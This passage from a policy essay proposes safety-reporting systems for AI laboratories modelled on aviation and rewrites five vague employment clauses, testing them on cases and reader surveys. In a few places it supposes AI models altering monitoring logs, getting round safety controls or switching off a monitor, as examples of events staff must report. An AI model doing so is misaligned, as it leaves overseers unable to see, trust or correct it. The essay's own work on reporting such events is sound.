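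Aviation's approach is harder to apply to AI safety reports, because the person making one discloses information on purpose. A pilot who admits flying at the wrong altitude gives a rival airline nothing useful, but a researcher who explains why a model has become hard to monitor may have to reveal how it works. If a laboratory copied aviation's rule that deliberate acts are not protected, it would fail to protect the reports it most needed. To cover them, it would have to promise separately that giving necessary information to a named recipient is not a breach.

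The company could also control where the information goes by letting an outside reviewer read locked copies of the evidence on company hardware. This would be slower than sending a file, and the reviewer would have to trust the company not to alter the records, but nobody would need to take confidential information out of the building.

Confidentiality would be harder to protect at AI laboratories than in aviation. Once NASA removes a pilot's name and flight number from a report about a common mistake, thousands of other pilots could have written it. A laboratory report may concern a test result that only a few people have seen. Several laboratories could pool their reports to hide each author among more people, but a shared collection of their weaknesses would strongly attract hackers. They could reduce this risk by pooling only general descriptions, such as "a model altered its monitoring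 logs", and keeping the evidence separate.

At an AI laboratory, the promise of immunity would also have to come from the employer. NASA's system limits what the FAA can do to a pilot, but does not stop her airline from dismissing her. Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program, which usually protects employees from discipline by the airline as well. A committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union decides by consensus which reports to accept. It rejects those that involve crimes, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification, or intentional disregard for safety.

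A laboratory could set up a similar committee with a security manager, a member elected by staff and an outside expert. Since most laboratories have no union, the elected member would need protection from dismissal during the term and for some time after. The committee would also need to see secret material, which some executives would resist. But a laboratory that lets outside evaluators work inside the company on its own hardware already trusts a few carefully chosen outsiders with secrets.

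## Five common clauses rewritten and tested

A laboratory can test a rule before adopting it by applying the wording to specific cases. The five vague clauses below resemble ones companies use, but they and their rewrites are invented examples, not any company's text or legal advice. A real American contract would need additions, such as the notice about trade-secret immunity.

### Confidentiality

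> Old: Employees must keep sensitive company information confidential and share it only where appropriate.

> New: Do not knowingly give restricted information to anyone outside the company. Restricted information means model weights, source code, customer data, the company's legal advice, and unpublished facts about how our models work, how we train and test them, or how they behave. Never sell or trade it, whatever your reason. You may give your own lawyer, or a public authority with powers where you work, the parts that you reasonably believe show a breach of law or a serious danger, even if the danger breaks no law. Leave out weights, customer conversations and the company's legal advice. You do not need permission to do this, and you do not have to tell us. Nothing in these rules limits your legal rights, including any right to a government reward.

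The word "knowingly" protects an employee who attaches the wrong file to an email. It also means the company has to prove what a careless employee knew, so it may have to deal with carelessness through training or access limits.

The list replaces "sensitive", but it leaves out things the company may want to protect, such as a launch date or a planned merger. Adding each one would make the clause longer. "Unpublished facts" is deliberately broad, because a narrower phrase might not cover test results. The permissions later in the clause keep the ban from blocking safety reports.

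The phrase "whatever your reason" means the company does not have to argue about why someone sold information. It also means the rule would cover someone who took a consulting fee from a safety charity for information he believed would save lives.

Under the phrase "with powers where you work", an employee could not hand a design to a foreign intelligence service and claim it was a report. OpenAI's wording is wider and covers any national, state or local body that enforces laws or may lawfully receive reports, with no limit on the country. However, an engineer in San Francisco could not rely on the narrower version to contact the European AI Office.

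The SEC's order against KBR contains similar wording, but it covers only reports of possible violations of federal law and other reports that federal law protects. The new clause also covers dangers that are legal, so more secrets will reach officials, some of whom will have no power to act on them. What counts as "serious" is still a matter of judgement.

### Contact with outside experts

> Old: Consult outside parties only through appropriate channels and with proper authorisation.

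> New: The staff site lists approved outside experts, with each one's current work and company adviser. You may talk to a listed expert about that work, in private and without asking first. You may share test results, logs and your reasons for concern. Do not share weights, source code, customer data, the company's legal advice or design details, such as a model's training data mix or a diagram of its layers. You may say that a design worries you and what harm it could do. If you are unsure, ask the adviser, who will reply in writing within two working days. We will not discipline you for following that reply. You may discuss anything with anyone unless it is restricted information.

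With a list, two managers can look up an expert's name to check whether the expert has approval. But somebody has to keep the list current, and the right expert for an employee's urgent question may not be on it.

The list has to describe each outside expert's work because these experts do very different jobs. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, reviews of the company's testing methods, and specialists who try a model on real tasks from their own field. A biologist checking a model's answers about viruses, for example, does not need the logs of a hacking incident.

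The phrase "in private and without asking first" reflects a proposal METR made in October 2026, a day before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI has a stricter rule for Apollo Research. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. That works like a duty to notify the company, since OpenAI learns who wanted to talk. The rule also has two advantages that the new clause gives up: OpenAI can brief staff beforehand and trace leaks more easily.

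Anthropic's rule for METR, described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), is closer to the new clause because it lets staff talk freely except about a few closed categories, such as details of model architecture. The new clause adds examples of what counts as a detail and lets an employee say that a design worries her. Even that general statement could reveal to an outsider what the laboratory is considering building.

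The promise about the adviser's reply protects employees who ask, but a cautious adviser may find it easiest to refuse everything. The laboratory could count refusals each quarter and read a sample of them.

### Devices and messaging

> Old: Use approved tools for company business, and use company systems responsibly.

> New: Keep restricted information on the systems listed on the security page. Do not copy it to a personal device or account, or send it through an unlisted app, except to make a report that the confidentiality rule allows. For such a report, copy only pages that your job already lets you open. You may use any app, including one that deletes messages, if the messages contain no restricted information and Legal has not told you to keep them. If you open something that was not meant for you, stop reading, do not copy it, and tell Security within one working day. We will not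 discipline you for opening it by mistake.

The new clause depends on what a message contains, which is fairer than banning an app but harder to enforce. An investigator enforcing a complete ban on Signal only has to find work messages in the app, but under the new clause has to show that a message contained restricted information, even though the message may no longer exist.

A laboratory can make up for some of this with technical controls. METR lets only approved devices log in to most of its services, and only authorised machines can decrypt certain sensitive material. A file is less likely to leak through a personal phone that cannot open it, whatever the rule on messaging apps.

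The exception for reports stops the device rule from cancelling the permission in the confidentiality rule. It also allows some secrets onto home computers, where they are easier to steal. If the exception covers only copies of pages an employee can already open, it won't protect somebody who searches other teams' folders, but it may also exclude the best evidence.

The promise about misdirected messages gives people a reason to report quickly. A snoop could claim to have opened an email by accident, but access records should show whether it happened once or twenty times. After the October dismissals, OpenAI said in a statement published by Financial Express that it would "continue to be extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The statement doesn't specify how quickly an employee must own up or whether OpenAI would forgive a second mistake. The new clause specifies how quickly she must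 report, but still doesn't cover repeat mistakes.

### Public statements

> Old: Do not say anything in public that could harm the company's reputation.

> New: You may give your opinion of the company, its products and its safety work in public, good or bad, without permission. Do not claim to speak for the company unless the communications team has agreed. Saying where you work does not count as claiming to speak for the company. Do not reveal restricted information, or state as fact something you know is false. An opinion does not break this rule just because readers guess that it draws on inside knowledge.

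Almost any criticism "could" harm a reputation, so the old clause forbids almost all of it. The new clause will sometimes allow statements that embarrass the company at a bad moment, such as the week before it sells shares.

Statements by OpenAI staff would test both versions. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Readers probably took that more seriously because of his job, but few would have mistaken it for the company's forecast. The sentence about naming an employer protects such posts, though an occasional headline will blur the difference between an employee's view and the company's.

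The ban on known falsehoods lets the company act against deliberate lies. The company has to prove that the employee knew her statement was false, which will be difficult if she misunderstood a test.

METR allows its staff to comment on laboratories only from public information. This rule suits an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets, but it would almost completely silence a laboratory's own staff. The last sentence of the new clause therefore allows informed criticism even if it sometimes hints at non-public information.

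### Raising concerns in good faith

> Old: Employees must raise concerns promptly, constructively and in good faith through the proper channels.

> New: You may report anything about our models, practices or decisions that you think could harm people. Tell any manager, the safety team or the anonymous line. You must report at once if model weights are missing or a model has got round a safety control outside a test. You do not need proof. We will not punish you for a report, even if it was late, badly worded or wrong, unless you knew it was false. This promise is legally binding and covers employees, contractors and former staff. Contractors may come to us without telling their own employer. A report does not excuse a separate breach of these rules.

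A general duty to report can discourage reports. An engineer who noticed a problem in March and has said nothing by June would have to admit a breach to raise it. The new clause limits the duty to two urgent events and bars punishment for late reports. Some people will take advantage of this and delay, but the company can still discipline anyone who never reports a missing model.

The word "constructively" lets a manager punish a reporter for her manner instead of answering her report. In its policy, OpenAI similarly expects staff to raise concerns "thoughtfully, constructively, and in a timely way". That is reasonable advice, but a company should not make it a condition of protection. A company that drops this condition will have to read some very rude reports and handle the worst under its harassment policy.

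OpenAI protects people whose reports rest on a reasonable belief. The new clause protects everyone except people who lie, so a nervous employee doesn't have to decide whether her belief is reasonable before she reports it. It also protects someone who sends a baseless report every week, and staff will have to read each one. OpenAI's appendix for the European Union moves in the same direction by protecting good-faith reports even when it is uncertain how a law applies.

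The clause includes the words "legally binding" because, as AIWI points out, the at-will wording in American technology contracts typically preserves management's full discretion, regardless of any promise in a separate policy. A binding promise will expose the company to more lawsuits, including some bad ones. The company's lawyers would also have to remove any sentence that contradicts the promise from the employment contract.

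### The six cases

The table gives the most natural reading of each set of clauses.

| Case | Old clauses | New clauses | Deciding words in the new clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher sends an authorised outside expert a proposal stripped of secrets | Unclear | Permitted | "anything that is not restricted information" |
| An engineer sends a state attorney general a screenshot of a skipped safety test | Unclear | Permitted | "a public authority with powers where you work" |
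| An employee posts that they dislike much of what the company does | Forbidden | Permitted | "good or bad, without permission" |
| Someone sells a model design to a rival and claims a safety motive | Forbidden | Forbidden | "Never sell or trade it, whatever your reason" |
| A contractor finds dangerous logs and reports them to the laboratory | Unclear | Permitted | "without telling their own employer" |
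| An employee opens a misdirected email and reports it at once | Unclear | Permitted | "by mistake" |

The old clauses work well for the sale, because no manager would call it "appropriate". They fail in cases where a well-meaning employee needs to know what is allowed. The new clauses do better partly because their drafter already knew the six cases, so it would be fairer to test them on versions of those cases with slightly different facts.

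### Cases that stay hard

Suppose the researcher removes every diagram and model name from her proposal but still asks companies not to build models that reason without writing down their steps. She may send the proposal to anybody if it is only an opinion about the industry. But if a reader could work out from it that her own laboratory is building such a model, it would reveal an unpublished fact, and she may send it only to a listed expert who works on that subject. The expert may also work for two organisations at once, as Greenblatt did, and a listing for analysing incident logs would not cover plans for future models. She should ask the adviser and accept a two-day delay.

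The engineer's screenshot may include a customer's conversation. She has to crop it out, although officials may trust a cropped image less. She could tell them where to find the original. The case is harder if neither the law nor the company's safety framework required the skipped test. To be protected, she then needs a reasonable belief that there is a serious danger, but a skipped test shows only that nobody checked. Managers could easily disagree about whether her belief was reasonable. The laboratory could reduce the problem by promising to protect any report that it skipped a test listed in its launch plan.

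The man with the model design might give it to the rival for free, saying he wants the company to fix a flaw, and then take a job with the rival three months later at double the pay. The gift breaks the rule whether or not he expected a job. But if the laboratory reserves its harshest penalty for sales, it has to decide whether the gift was really a sale, and messages about the job would be better evidence than his account of his motives. If he had also reported the flaw to the attorney general, the laboratory could still dismiss him for giving the design away, but it should expect to have to prove that this was the real reason.

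The contractor's case is hard because two companies have power over her. Under OpenAI's policy, she must decide whether a problem involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency before she knows whom to tell first. Suppose she finds logs showing that a model switched off a monitor last week. An OpenAI engineer probably started the run, but she may not know whether that "involves" him or whether the shutdown still counts as an emergency. The new clause spares her this decision, but the laboratory's promise does not bind the agency that employs her.

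A laboratory could extend the promise of no retaliation to contractors through its agreements with suppliers, which already control much of what contractors do. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), for example, form part of its agreements with subcontractors and apply to all their personnel who handle confidential data. A similar term could forbid suppliers from punishing anyone for reporting a danger to the laboratory. Some suppliers would charge more to accept it, and an agency could still respond to a report by moving the worker to another client and calling the move routine.

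The case of the misdirected email is much harder if the email shows that an executive knew about the skipped test. The employee must stop reading and may not copy it, because her job did not entitle her to open it. She may still tell the attorney general what she remembers, since the confidentiality clause lets her report facts as well as documents, though her word alone may not persuade anyone. Letting her keep a copy would preserve the evidence, but it would also reward people who deliberately open executives' email and claim it was an accident. Security could instead lock a copy as soon as she reports the mistake, but that works only if the executive has no control over Security.

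### Testing a draft on readers

Drafters cannot easily judge their own wording, because they know what they meant. Before adopting a clause, a laboratory could give it to ten staff and ten managers with a set of cases. Each reader would mark every case as forbidden, permitted or unclear, and underline the words that decided it. They should answer alone and anonymously, because people who are unsure tend to copy one another.

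Suppose 11 of the 20 readers say the old clause on outside experts forbids the researcher's proposal, and the other nine say the clause permits it. The clause has failed despite the majority, because two readers chosen at random would disagree slightly more often than they agreed. Twenty readers form 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2). Both readers say "forbidden" in 55 of those pairs (11 × 10 ÷ 2) and "permitted" in 36 (9 × 8 ÷ 2), so 91 pairs agree, or 48%.

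The laboratory also needs to know which readers said "forbidden", because the same total can have different consequences.

| Staff who say "forbidden" | Managers who say "forbidden" | Likely result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Staff share the proposal and managers punish them | State the ban plainly, or drop it |
| 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Staff keep quiet about something most managers would allow | Add an express permission |
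| 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | The outcome depends on who is involved | Rewrite the words that readers underlined |

If 19 of 20 readers say that the new clause permits the proposal, 171 of the 190 pairs of readers agree, or 90%. The drafter should still ask the remaining reader which words led to the different answer, since that person may have found a real fault in the clause.

Twenty readers are enough to find a bad clause but not to measure a small improvement. If 11 of 20 randomly chosen readers say "forbidden", the share of all staff at a large company who would say the same could plausibly be from about 34% to 74%. A change from 11 to 13 after a rewrite could easily be luck, while a change from 11 to 19 probably isn't.

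Readers can agree on how an overbroad rule applies, so the drafter should write down her intended answers before the test and compare them with the readers' answers. She should also include some cases that someone else wrote after she finished the draft, because she may have fitted the wording to the cases she already knew.

The test should also ask readers, "Would you do this yourself?" to distinguish unclear wording from fear. If 19 readers say the clause permits a report to the attorney general but only eight would make one, another rewrite is unlikely to help much. The laboratory should look at its penalties and what happened to the last person who made a report.

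A laboratory can run the same test on rules already in force. The three dismissed researchers warned in an open letter, quoted by Engadget, that OpenAI's employees "are now unclear on where they stand". If OpenAI gave its written policies and some invented cases to 20 of its staff and managers, it would learn how clear those policies are. The answers could not settle whether the dismissals were fair. Current staff also know how the real cases ended, which may make them quicker to say "forbidden", so OpenAI should also test some readers from outside the company.
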